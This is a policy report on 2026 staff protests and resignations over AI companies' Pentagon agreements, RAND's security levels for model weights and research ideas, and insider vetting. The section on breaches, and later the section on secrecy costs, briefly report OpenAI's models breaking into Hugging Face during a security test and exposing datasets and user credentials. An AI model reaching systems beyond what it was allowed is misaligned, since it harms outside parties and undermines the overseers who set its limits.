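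Anthropic's leaders, not protesting staff, made the decision to refuse. The refusal helped the company recruit, at least for a while, because it gave specialists who wanted the same restrictions somewhere to go. But Anthropic did not refuse all military work. In March the armed forces were still using Claude to support their bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Specialists who wanted nothing to do with war would therefore not have avoided it by joining Anthropic.

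OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Some of its staff objected, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, admitted the rush had looked opportunistic and sloppy. On the next working day he announced that he was negotiating additions to the agreement. Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research, resigned the day after that, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw robotics hardware, announced her resignation a few days later, according to Mint, an Indian business newspaper. The resignations came too late to have prompted the additions, but OpenAI may have hoped that the changes would stop people from leaving. The company says the agreement rules out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

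### The campaign inside Google

Turner began lobbying Google's management in early 2026. He thought the company would hardly miss 100 ordinary research engineers, but might change course to keep a few people it could not easily replace. He also expected a large group to break up if Google offered some members bonuses to stay. So he focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models. Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking him to oppose an agreement with the Pentagon.

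In March Dean joined more than 30 OpenAI and Google employees in filing a court brief in support of Anthropic. Turner quotes a *New York Times* report that the brief added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google, which had dropped Maven in 2018 after a staff protest. These officials hesitated because they remembered that protest, although the staff had not yet changed Google's policy this time.

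Turner also wrote a 25-page counter-proposal with the help of legal experts. It would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and the profiling of people who were not under specific suspicion, but allowed uses such as missile defence. A seven-seat review body, with two seats for Google's cloud business, would have advised on contracts and could have delayed them by up to ten days. If management overruled the body, the company's AI staff would have learned of it in an annual report. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, passed the proposal to two senior policy staff. Turner says they never evaluated it, though he saw only part of what management was doing.

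Google signed the agreement in late April, hours after more than 600 employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai in a letter to reject all classified work. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed the letter openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). The letter later reached about 1,000 signatures, far fewer than the 4,000 against Maven. That difference may exaggerate the decline in opposition, because a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues had not heard of the agreement or the letter.

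The agreement lets the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful government purpose. It says the model should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Google has no veto over lawful military decisions and must change its safety filters if the government asks. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thought OpenAI's terms offered somewhat more protection, but noted OpenAI had published only part of its contract.

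Google could also defend its decision more easily than in 2018, because several competitors had accepted similar terms. On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google could argue that refusing would lose it business without keeping AI out of those networks. It could also point to what had happened to Anthropic.

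DeepMind staff in London then tried to organise through two unions, which asked Google to recognise them as representatives of about 1,000 people. The staff wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli armed forces from using its AI, and to restore its promise on weapons. Their plans included strikes in which they would stop work on products such as Gemini. According to Fortune (2026), 98% of those who voted in one of the unions supported the bid, but DeepMind employees as a whole were not balloted. Google had ten working days to agree or accept mediation before the unions could start a legal process. Even if the unions had won that process, they would have had limited power over military contracts, because compulsory recognition in Britain covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays.

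### Who left, and why

Several people left OpenAI and Google during these disputes, but not all of them blamed military work.

| Person | Position | Announced or left in 2026 | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Schwarzer | Vice president of research, OpenAI | March | Trusted colleagues at Anthropic, its values and a return to hands-on research |
| Caitlin Kalinowski | Robotics hardware, OpenAI | March | Too little deliberation about surveillance and autonomous weapons |
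| Alex Turner | AI safety researcher, Google DeepMind | June | Google's agreement with the Pentagon |
| René Mayrhofer | Android security director, Google | June | A management that had lost its moral compass |
| John Jumper | Researcher, Google DeepMind | June | A move to Anthropic |
| Jeff Dean | Chief scientist, Google | August | A new start-up |
| Andreas Kirsch | Researcher, Google DeepMind | October | Inadequate oversight of military and classified use |
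| Sofia Liguori | Research engineer, Google DeepMind | October | Google's work for the American and Israeli armed forces |

These explanations are evidence of motive, but they don't prove that the agreements caused the departures. Turner had started thinking about leaving in February and writes that he would probably have stayed a few more months if Google had not signed, so the agreement may mainly have hastened his departure. Liguori had also come to doubt that general-purpose AI would benefit society, so a different contract might not have kept her.

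Schwarzer mentioned Anthropic's values but not OpenAI's contract, so counting him as a protester goes beyond what he wrote. Turner criticised Dean for staying after Google signed its agreement and later praised him for leaving, but conceded that nothing public connected his departure with the agreement either.

Competition for researchers was intense anyway. Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein model AlphaFold, was one of several people who left DeepMind that summer. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, treats these departures as a sign of trouble in the AI race. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late at the time, which gave ambitious researchers another reason to leave. A rise in departures after April would therefore, on its own, be weak evidence of the agreement's effect.

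What people give up is better evidence of their motives than what they say. Researchers usually receive a large bonus for joining a competitor, but Turner turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his account. Someone who moves to a better-paid job may cite principles because it is convenient. But people who object to military work may leave without saying why because they fear for their careers, so public statements could also undercount objectors.

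### What the protests changed

Google gave up Maven, and OpenAI agreed to add terms after criticism from both staff and customers. Google's April 2026 agreement went ahead, and the departures in October did not reverse it. On 1 December, *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* (Dennis, 2026) still listed Google among the companies cleared to supply AI to the Pentagon's classified networks. Turner reports that Google did stop bidding for a drone project in 2026 after an ethics review, but he does not claim that the protests were responsible.

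The departures removed few people from military AI. Of the eight people in the table, five objected publicly to military agreements or to how their company had handled them. They equal 0.1% of the roughly 5,000 technical staff that Scher and colleagues estimate the top AI companies employ. The true number is higher, since the BBC reported that others had left or were preparing to. But Mayrhofer worked on phone security and Kalinowski on robots, so this group includes people who did not build the models the Pentagon wanted.

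Not all of their next jobs were clearly civilian either. Mayrhofer planned to continue research on privacy and encryption, and Dean's start-up is meant to automate scientific experiments. But Schwarzer joined a company that was in court partly because it wanted to keep supplying the government on its own terms.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether Google and OpenAI replaced the people who left, because large AI companies hire all the time and seldom say whose work a recruit takes over. The replacement rate in the redirection formula is probably high for most of these jobs. Dean is the most likely exception, and his departure was harder to make up for because three senior colleagues left with him. If all four had threatened to resign before Google signed, they might have had more influence than the 600 people who signed the letter. There is no public evidence that they made such a threat,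 so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

### Support for military work

Petitions include only people who object, but two older surveys covered a wider group. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, reports a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were much less opposed to other military work, especially logistics. Aiken, Kagan and Page surveyed 160 AI professionals in American industry for a 2020 publication by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Most of these professionals were positive or neutral about working on projects funded by the Defense Department.

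Both surveys predate today's language models and the 2026 agreements, so their results may no longer hold. But several people who left in 2026 made the same distinction between kinds of military work. Kalinowski wrote that AI has an important role in national security. Turner thought the letter against all classified work set the limit in the wrong place, but he signed it because he preferred that limit to none.

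Supporters of military AI mostly argue that rivals will not slow down. Cameron Chell, the head of the drone maker Draganfly, told Dennis that it would therefore be irresponsible for American forces to hold back. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, made a similar case for adopting AI quickly. Chell also said that Google's engineers could act on their principles because AI had made them so well paid. He sells military drones, but his point about pay is fair, because an engineer with a family and fewer job offers takes a bigger risk by resigning.

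Hassabis argues that AI companies need to work with democratic governments because countries are competing for leadership in AI. He also believes he can do more good by taking part in decisions than by staying out of them. Turner replies that Hassabis took part in this decision and obtained no binding limit. This is a reasonable criticism of the contract, although outsiders can't know what the Pentagon would have demanded if nobody at Google had objected.

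Google tells its staff it is proud to work with the armed forces. It says it checks every public-sector contract against its AI principles and acceptable-use rules, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. But this check happens before Google signs, and Kirsch objected to what happens afterwards. Once a model runs on a classified network, Google seems to have little ability to see how the Pentagon uses it.

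Chell responds to such worries by saying that a person still makes the final decision to fire. Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, doubts that this is enough. She says that if AI selects hundreds of targets in a short time, it is almost impossible for a person to check them properly. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once directed Project Maven, has also questioned whether the armed forces are adopting AI too quickly to test it rigorously.

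## Protecting model weights and research ideas inside a company

Google and OpenAI could not stop people from resigning in 2026, but a company can limit how much any one employee can take. It can keep its model weights on a few guarded servers. Research ideas are harder to control, because the people who work on them have to know them. The most detailed plans for protecting both come from RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) covers theft of the weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the same scheme to algorithmic insights in July 2026.

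Both studies describe what a company would need to stop an attacker of a given strength. The company still has to decide which models and ideas are worth that effort.

### Five strengths of attacker

RAND defines attackers by what they can put into a single operation.

| Strength | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | Other advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist hackers | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
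| 2 | Individual professional hackers | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own computer infrastructure |
| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Extensive infrastructure or, for an insider, access |
| 4 | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover |
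| 5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000, some with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Access built up over decades |

RAND puts insiders in the same category as criminal groups, even though an insider may have no money and no hacking skills, because it thinks that defending against either takes about the same investment. The leading countries can each run more than 100 operations a year at strength 4 on RAND's scale, but they reserve strength 5 for a handful of targets. How much security a company needs against a foreign state therefore depends on how badly that state wants what the company has.

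Each security level should stop most attackers in the category with the same number, and includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND is less confident about the top of the scale, where it says only that one could plausibly claim to stop most attacks. It also warns that strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another, as when a company has excellent network security but anyone can walk into the building.

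A company can choose different levels of security for its weights and its ideas. If it thinks attackers are mainly after the weights, for example, it might protect them at level 4 and its ideas at level 2. But protecting the ideas also requires protecting the weights, because someone who has the weights can sometimes work out how the company made the model.

### Keeping the weights in one place

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and most employees need to use the model but not to read the file. RAND's scheme therefore relies on central storage. From level 2 up, the company keeps the weights only on servers, never on laptops, and tracks every copy. Most other protections depend on this, because a thief could otherwise take a less secure copy.

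At level 3, the company gives fewer people access to the weights. Those people use the model through software that makes the file hard to copy, and sensitive steps need more than one person's approval. At level 4, the company isolates the storage and installs hardware that limits how fast data can leave it. It also uses confidential computing, which protects data even while a processor is working on them. At level 5, the company keeps weights that customers aren't currently using on a network with no outside connection, and even authorised staff can't take large amounts of data out of the room. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5.

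Limiting how fast data can leave a server helps protect model weights because the files are so large. At one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte file takes nearly 12 days to send, which gives the security team time to notice. The same limit would barely delay the theft of a two-page description of a training method, since its roughly 5,000 characters would leave in a two-hundredth of a second. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits even for weights. Some considered them very effective and easy to work under, while others expected them to disrupt legitimate work without stopping any attackers.

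The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the company cuts that number to a few dozen or fewer, while others thought this unnecessary or unrealistic. Better software would ease this tradeoff by letting researchers keep using a model without being able to copy it.

In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet reach level 5. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still counts protecting weights against the strongest attackers among the hardest problems in AI security. It proposes special hardware to store and protect the weights. It also warns that a theft could erase years of technological advantage. That estimate seems too high for the theft of a single model, since open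 models trailed the best closed ones by only about four months on average in early 2026.

### Dividing up the ideas

RAND left model designs out of its 2024 study partly because an engineer can memorize one and many colleagues need to know it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues address such knowledge by listing six properties of an insight. Size, access, medium and observability affect how hard it is to protect, while transferability and shelf life affect how much a thief would want it. The table applies them to an imaginary training recipe, a set of techniques and settings that lets a company train a model with much less computing power than its competitors.

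| Property | Question | The training recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much would someone have to copy or remember? | Perhaps a few pages |
| Access | Who needs it for their work? | The training team, and other teams that need parts of it |
| Medium | Where does it exist? | In code, documents and people's memories |
| Observability | Can outsiders infer it from the finished model? | Probably not, if it leaves no visible trace |
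| Transferability | Does it work on other models and machines? | The more widely it works, the more competitors can use it |
| Shelf life | How long before others find it or something better? | Possibly only months |

People need the recipe in several forms to do their jobs, so a company can't lock it in one place. But it can use compartmentalization, which means showing each person only the part needed for their work, to limit how many people know the whole recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this the central measure for protecting ideas and show how it works by following one request through the levels.

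Suppose a researcher on the data team wants to know how well a training recipe works with different kinds of data, so her team can decide which data to prepare next. At a company with no protection, a colleague might paste the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she might download it to her laptop.

At level 1, the company encrypts and logs its messages and makes everyone sign in securely. But any employee can still open the recipe, so an attacker needs access to only one employee's account.

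At level 2, she can't open it. Her manager asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how the results vary with the data. No technical barrier stops the head of the team from sending the rest, so this depends on good judgement.

At level 3, the recipe is kept in a codeword compartment open only to people on a list. Someone on the list writes a summary for another team, leaving out the techniques. The system logs the transfer and raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged material before. An insider who asked one team after another for information would therefore attract attention.

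At level 4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an attacker who controls all of the data team's servers still can't read the recipe. Two people must approve the summary. The recipient's copy carries a mark that identifies her if it leaks, and her computer tracks any new document she bases on it.

At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who aren't allowed to see technical content. Two researchers write the answer, a security officer checks it, and two people carry it on a storage device to a handover point. Nobody belongs to both compartments, and anyone moving between them may first have to spend time away from sensitive work.

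The rest of her working life changes too.

| | By level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Encrypted and centrally managed | Company devices only, no USB drives, limits on screenshots | No AI programming assistants run by outside companies | Used for this work only at approved sites |
| Meetings | Only people who need the information | Notes and whiteboards not left in view | Soundproof rooms for the most sensitive subjects | Only inside the secure area |
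| Office | Ordinary office security | Screens hidden from the windows | No Wi-Fi or personal devices, biometric entry, searches on leaving | Separate, isolated buildings |
| Travel | No special rule | No special rule | Approval in advance, especially for high-risk countries | Some trips forbidden |
| Home life | No sensitive ideas in private emails or texts | No work on personal devices | Remote work only from approved addresses, duty to report relationships that could expose her to pressure | No remote work, and possibly housing on site |

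Dividing knowledge helped to slow Britain's bomb project but did not stop it. Within a company, it protects some kinds of ideas better than others. Suppose a company splits a method among three compartments, and an attacker has an independent 20% chance of getting into each. The attacker has a 0.8% chance of getting all three parts (0.2³), but a 49% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.8³). Compartments therefore protect a method well if it is useless without all its parts. They give much less protection to an idea as compact as the transformer, because at least one compartment has to contain all of it.

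The company's own AI tools can also weaken the separation between teams. A programming assistant that can read all of the company's code may reveal one team's work to someone on another team who is not allowed to see it. The company therefore has to limit each tool's access to what the person using it is allowed to see.

### How RAND arrived at the levels

For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts (31 according to the study's conclusion), including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists. It identified 38 routes by which someone might steal weights and sorted them into nine categories, from stolen passwords to human spies. RAND generally included a route only if there was evidence that attackers had used it somewhere, or if most experts who commented on it thought it likely.

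The 2026 study identified 44 routes, six of them new, in the same nine categories. The new routes include the risk from former employees, conversations that draw out information, and several forms of watching or listening. These matter more for ideas than for weights, because a terabyte of data is too much to capture in these ways.

The 2026 study's main source was a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and another ten contributed separately. They answered yes or no to whether each kind of attacker could use a given route and whether defences could counter it. RAND combined the answers into scores on a five-point scale and compared the attackers' scores with those of the defences. A large gap suggested that a security level was too weak or stricter than necessary. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and asked participants to comment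 on a draft.

The participants were most concerned about human contact, including spies who recruit or pressure employees and employees who say too much in casual conversation or at a conference. They thought even the weakest attackers could exploit some routes, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. It would therefore make sense for many companies to correct such mistakes before paying for soundproof rooms.

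They agreed on levels 1 and 2 but not on the strictest measures. Some cybersecurity specialists questioned whether shielded buildings and soundproofing were worth the money, but most people with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential against a hostile state. The 2024 experts had differed even more widely. Some believed the level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

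All these levels are based on expert judgement, not on a count of breaches at AI companies. Nobody has shown that a company at level 3 loses fewer secrets than one at level 2. The ranking of human contact may also partly reflect who took part. Three of the 20 experts specialised in human spying and only one in AI research, so AI researchers, who would have to work under the rules, had little say in the scores.

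A study limited to published breaches would also be biased, because it would make the strongest attackers look less dangerous than they are. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public.

### What companies promise and what outsiders can check

A November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with published safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier. These frameworks describe the tests and precautions a company plans to adopt as its models become more capable, but not all of them include a security target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal groups and insiders, which corresponds roughly to RAND's level 3. Others have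 made no public commitment on security.

Anthropic made one of the earliest specific promises to protect model weights. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes the company's commitment to make theft by attackers without state backing unlikely before training or storing models above a certain level of risk. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had put this standard into effect for Claude Opus 4. This is a claim about results, and outsiders can't tell from it how many people have access to the weights or whether the controls work.

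Few outsiders had enough access to check how well AI companies protected their model weights and research ideas. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed outside assessments of leading AI companies as of December 2025. Most assessors could use a company's models only as ordinary customers do. They mainly tested what the models could do and looked much less at how the company was run. The few who saw more usually worked under confidential contracts, and the company could influence what they examined and published.

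Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would also cover information security. Auditors would see internal records, interview staff, and rate their confidence in their conclusions on a four-level scale. At the highest level, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and would benefit from more audits, so their recommendations call for more caution than their description of the access auditors have now.

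The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that, as of December 2025, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented. It also reports that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the victim might not know. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weaker evidence against spying than against theft by criminals who sell or publish what they take.

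Weights had leaked before then. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. Its examples are a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French developer Mistral in January 2024. Both companies had already shared the models with selected outsiders, which may be why the later report does not count the leaks as thefts. Security inside the companies would not have prevented either leak, because outsiders already had copies.

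Other breaches have exposed different kinds of information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a security test that went wrong. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials. American prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets by copying files about Google's computing systems, not the weights of a finished model.

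eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarises the distillation campaigns that American agencies described in September 2026. These campaigns did not require the weights either. A competitor that can learn enough from a model's answers has less reason to risk breaking in. Securing the weights does not stop distillation, so even perfect storage would protect only part of what a company wants to keep.

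### What secrecy costs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 1 and 2 to have little effect on daily work, and think many AI companies may already have reached them. Level 3 would cause noticeable inconvenience, but defence contractors and other regulated businesses already accept similar rules. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a company operates. Some of their measures, such as secure buildings and staff vetting, could take years to prepare, so a company has to start before it discovers a spy.

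Without security rules, the researcher could settle the request about the training recipe in minutes with a chat message. At level 5, several people have to handle the request, and she can't ask a quick follow-up question. She also never sees the recipe, so she can't notice if one of its steps conflicts with the way her team prepares the data. RAND recognises that strict separation is particularly difficult in AI research because it often combines ideas from different areas. Secrecy hampered covert biological weapons programmes in a similar way.

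RAND's experts argued most about security measures that would hurt productivity and company culture. Both sides generally accepted that the danger was real and that strong security would do this harm, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. They could not settle this with data because the study did not measure how much each security level slows research.

At least one company has publicly admitted that security controls slow its research. Conger's *Autonomous Threat* reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company said it was introducing strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". OpenAI gave no figure, and the controls it described would apply while it repaired the vulnerabilities, so we can learn little from its statement about how much permanent secrecy would slow research. The controls also limited what AI models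 could reach, not what researchers could tell one another.

A simple calculation shows how much would depend on such a figure. Let *s* be the share by which security measures slow research, *p* the amount by which they reduce the yearly chance of a serious leak, and *L* the months of lead that the leak would cost. For a company that cares only about its lead, the measures are worthwhile if

12 × *s* < *p* × *L*

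Suppose a leak would wipe out a four-month lead. Security measures that slow research by 10% set progress back by 1.2 months a year, so to be worthwhile they would have to reduce the chance of a leak by more than 30 percentage points, for example from 40% to below 10%. If they slow research by only 2%, a reduction of just over six points is enough. If they slow it by 30%, the reduction would have to be more than 90 points, which is possible only if a leak was otherwise almost certain.

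Based on these illustrative numbers, a company worried only about competitors would probably have trouble justifying level 4 or 5 for all its research. It could reduce the overall slowdown by applying the strictest rules only to the few teams with the most valuable ideas, but it would have to identify those ideas before people had talked about them freely. The calculation also leaves out harm to anyone outside the company. If an idea would help someone build a biological weapon, the public has a much greater interest in keeping it secret than the company has in protecting its lead, so a government might reasonably demand, or pay for, more security than the company would choose.

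## Screening people before and during sensitive work

Even a company that carefully divides up its ideas has to trust someone with each part, so RAND's higher security levels also include vetting.

### From background check to tip-off

The table lists the usual screening steps and who may take them in the United States, where many leading AI companies are based.

| Step | What it looks for | Who may do it |
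|---|---|---|
| Commercial background check | Criminal convictions, a false identity, invented jobs or degrees | Any employer, with the applicant's written consent |
| Government clearance | Debts, foreign contacts, drug use and other signs that someone is unreliable or open to pressure | Only the government, for people who need classified information |
| Continuing review | New debts, arrests or foreign ties | The government for people with clearances, and employers within the limits of privacy and employment law |
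| Monitoring of system use | Unusual downloads, log-ins or requests for access | Whoever owns the system, within the limits of privacy law |
| Reports by colleagues | Behaviour that leaves no record, such as odd questions about another team's work | Anyone, and people with clearances have a duty to report some things |

A commercial check is mostly a search of records, but a clearance investigation goes much further. According to *AI Security Priorities*, investigators look at a candidate's finances, foreign travel, drug use, mental health treatment, past jobs and social media. The candidate fills in long forms, gives fingerprints and may have to take a polygraph (lie detector) test. Some false answers can lead to prosecution as well as the loss of a job. The investigators then judge the whole person, so a debt or a foreign relative doesn't automatically rule someone out.

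People change after they are hired, so the American government used to reinvestigate people with security clearances every five or ten years. It has been replacing these reinvestigations with automated checks of criminal, financial and other records. Employers can also monitor how people use their computer systems. Software learns what each person normally does and raises an alert when they do something unusual, such as downloading hundreds of files from another team. Security staff then have to find out whether the person is stealing the files or has just changed projects.

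Companies can't use every screening method that governments use. IT World Canada notes that private companies in the United States may not use the polygraph, although people who work for government contractors often have to take government tests. The law makes a few exceptions, such as for firms that supply security guards. American employers also generally may not reject people because of their national origin, though they can reject someone who fails to get a clearance the job requires.

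### Clearance-like vetting at AI companies

*AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) calls the commercial checks that most technology companies use insufficient. These checks can't show whether someone has money troubles that a spy could exploit, dangerous contacts with a foreign intelligence service, or relatives whom a foreign state could threaten. The agenda gives two examples of the danger. North Koreans have obtained remote IT jobs at American companies with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, has been convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit.

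Neither example strongly supports deeper investigation before hiring. A company could catch many of the North Koreans by checking identities properly and meeting new staff in person. Ding already worked at Google when he began stealing files in 2021, shortly after a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer, according to the indictment described in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024). An investigation before he was hired could not have found that offer, so his case better supports continuing review and download monitoring.

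The agenda suggests two ways to adapt government vetting. One would extend formal clearances to AI researchers in sensitive jobs. The other would use only parts of the process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence services, without granting a clearance. Formal clearances normally require American citizenship, so the first option would exclude many of the foreign researchers AI companies depend on. The second could include them, but Congress might have to give companies or agencies new legal powers.

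Under either option, a company would set several levels of access, check people again when their access or circumstances changed, and employ security officers who know how clearances work. Government agencies would tell the company how foreign states were trying to recruit its staff. Formal clearances would also let the company bid for classified contracts and receive classified warnings. The agenda acknowledges that strict vetting could slow research and put off talented applicants. Such vetting could also leave a company dependent on the few people allowed to do a particular job.

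The experts behind the agenda gave government-backed vetting only modest support. At a workshop, fourteen people from industry, government and civil society scored possible projects for importance. After the researchers converted the scores to a scale that runs up to 100, vetting averaged about 24, compared with 47 for the top project, a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. Participants disagreed about vetting more than about the average project. Vetting came eleventh for cost-effectiveness and entered the final list only after the researchers had merged three similar projects. The workshop chose the priorities, but individual specialists wrote the arguments for them. The claim that commercial checks are insufficient is therefore an expert judgement, and nobody compared how many insiders got past each kind of check.

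### Why most people flagged are innocent

Hostile insiders are rare, and this limits what even an accurate check can do. Suppose a company has 10,000 staff, of whom 5 are hostile. Its screening correctly flags 90% of the hostile insiders but also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. On average:

hostile insiders flagged = 5 × 0.9 = 4.5

innocent staff flagged = 9,995 × 0.05 ≈ 500

share of flagged people who are hostile = 4.5 / 504 ≈ 0.9%

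The company would flag about 504 people, and fewer than 1 in 100 of them would be hostile. The check correctly clears 95% of loyal staff, but loyal people outnumber hostile ones by about 2,000 to 1, so it wrongly flags far more loyal people than it finds hostile ones. This is called the base-rate problem. For even half of the flagged people to be hostile, the check could wrongly flag only about 1 in 2,200 loyal people.

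The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US Energy Department, gives a similar hypothetical example in which 10,000 government employees, including 10 spies, take a polygraph test. The examiners can set the test to catch most of the spies or to accuse few loyal employees, but not both.

| | Company example | Polygraph set to catch most spies | Polygraph set to limit false alarms |
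|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile people among 10,000 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Hostile people flagged | 4.5 | 8 | 2 |
| Hostile people missed | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal people flagged | 500 | 1,598 | 39 |
| Share of flagged people who are hostile | 0.9% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The stricter setting classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. The review's figures are also based on a more accurate test than the research supports, so the real results would probably be worse.

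An employer that dismissed everyone it flagged would therefore mostly punish innocent people. The review recommends that agencies, if they use the polygraph at all, treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further and never as grounds for action against an employee. In the company example, a second check with the same accuracy would cut the number of people flagged from 504 to about 29, of whom 4 would be hostile. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but a loyal engineer with relatives abroad might fail both for the same reason. The National Research Council thought combining checks should help in theory but found no serious research on how well it works.

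A company can also screen fewer people. If only 50 employees can copy the model weights, screening with a 5% error rate will wrongly flag two or three of them, and the security team has time to investigate each case properly. Those 50 are also more likely than other employees to be spies or to be recruited by them, so a larger share of the people flagged will be hostile.

### How accurate the checks are

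Most of the research on accuracy is about the polygraph, and the National Research Council called this research "scanty and scientifically weak". Its committee drew on 57 studies, nearly all of them poor, which tested whether people were lying about a specific incident, usually a mock crime. The polygraph did much better than chance but was far from perfect. Screening is harder because the examiner asks vague questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information. A loyal employee who remembers a careless remark at dinner may react as strongly as a spy.

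Some people can also beat the test by deliberately changing their breathing or thoughts, and trained spies have the most reason to learn how. There was also evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may show the same bodily reactions as liars, which matters for any employer that tests people because of their background.

The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. It accepted that the test might still deter spies or lead people to confess, because many people believe it works. The same belief can make agencies careless about other precautions. Congress told the Energy Department to revise its polygraph programme in the light of the review. Four years later, the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed both expanding the programme and ending the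 screening as options.

People with clearances have leaked secrets despite much deeper checks than any AI company can make. Defense One's *China's Spies Are on the Offensive* (2019) describes Kevin Mallory, a former American intelligence officer who passed secrets to China, and two other former officers who pleaded guilty to espionage-related charges within about a year. One of the two, Ron Hansen, had taken money from Chinese agents for several years before the FBI caught him. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow.

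These cases prove that clearances don't stop every spy, but they can't show how many spies clearances do stop. Millions of Americans hold a clearance, and very few are ever convicted of spying. That could mean the investigations work, that most people would never spy anyway, or that many spies remain undiscovered. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a comparison group of similar people with the same access but no vetting, and no government would set up such an experiment.

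There is hardly any evidence about screening at AI companies. In 2024 John Carlin, a former Justice Department official who advised technology companies, told Axios that some smaller developers hadn't thought about insiders. Google and Microsoft had paid for counter-espionage programmes for years, but Ding's indictment still came more than two years after he allegedly began stealing files. Much may have changed since then, but AI companies don't normally publish how many people their checks flag, how many of those turn out to be hostile, or how many good applicants withdraw.

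Carlin himself advised starting with cheaper measures, such as listing the company's secrets and everyone with access to them. The base-rate calculation supports this advice, because a company can remove access that someone doesn't need without guessing whether that person is loyal.

### Screening by nationality or institution

Governments also screen foreign students and researchers before they arrive. In May 2020 President Trump signed Proclamation 10043, which bars Chinese citizens from graduate study or research in the United States if they have studied at, worked for or received money from institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. That strategy aims to make civilian technology available to the armed forces. Undergraduates and permanent residents are exempt. By September 2020 the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation. President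 Biden left it in force. The department hasn't published a full list of the institutions, so applicants may not know in advance whether the ban applies to them.

Since 2007, the UK's Academic Technology Approval Scheme has required many foreign postgraduates to get a certificate from the Foreign Office before they apply for a visa to study certain sensitive subjects, which include AI. The government extended the scheme to researchers in 2021. Applicants describe their planned work, education and funding, and officials decide whether the knowledge could help someone build weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional weapons. Citizens of the European Union, the United States, Japan and several other partner countries don't need a certificate.

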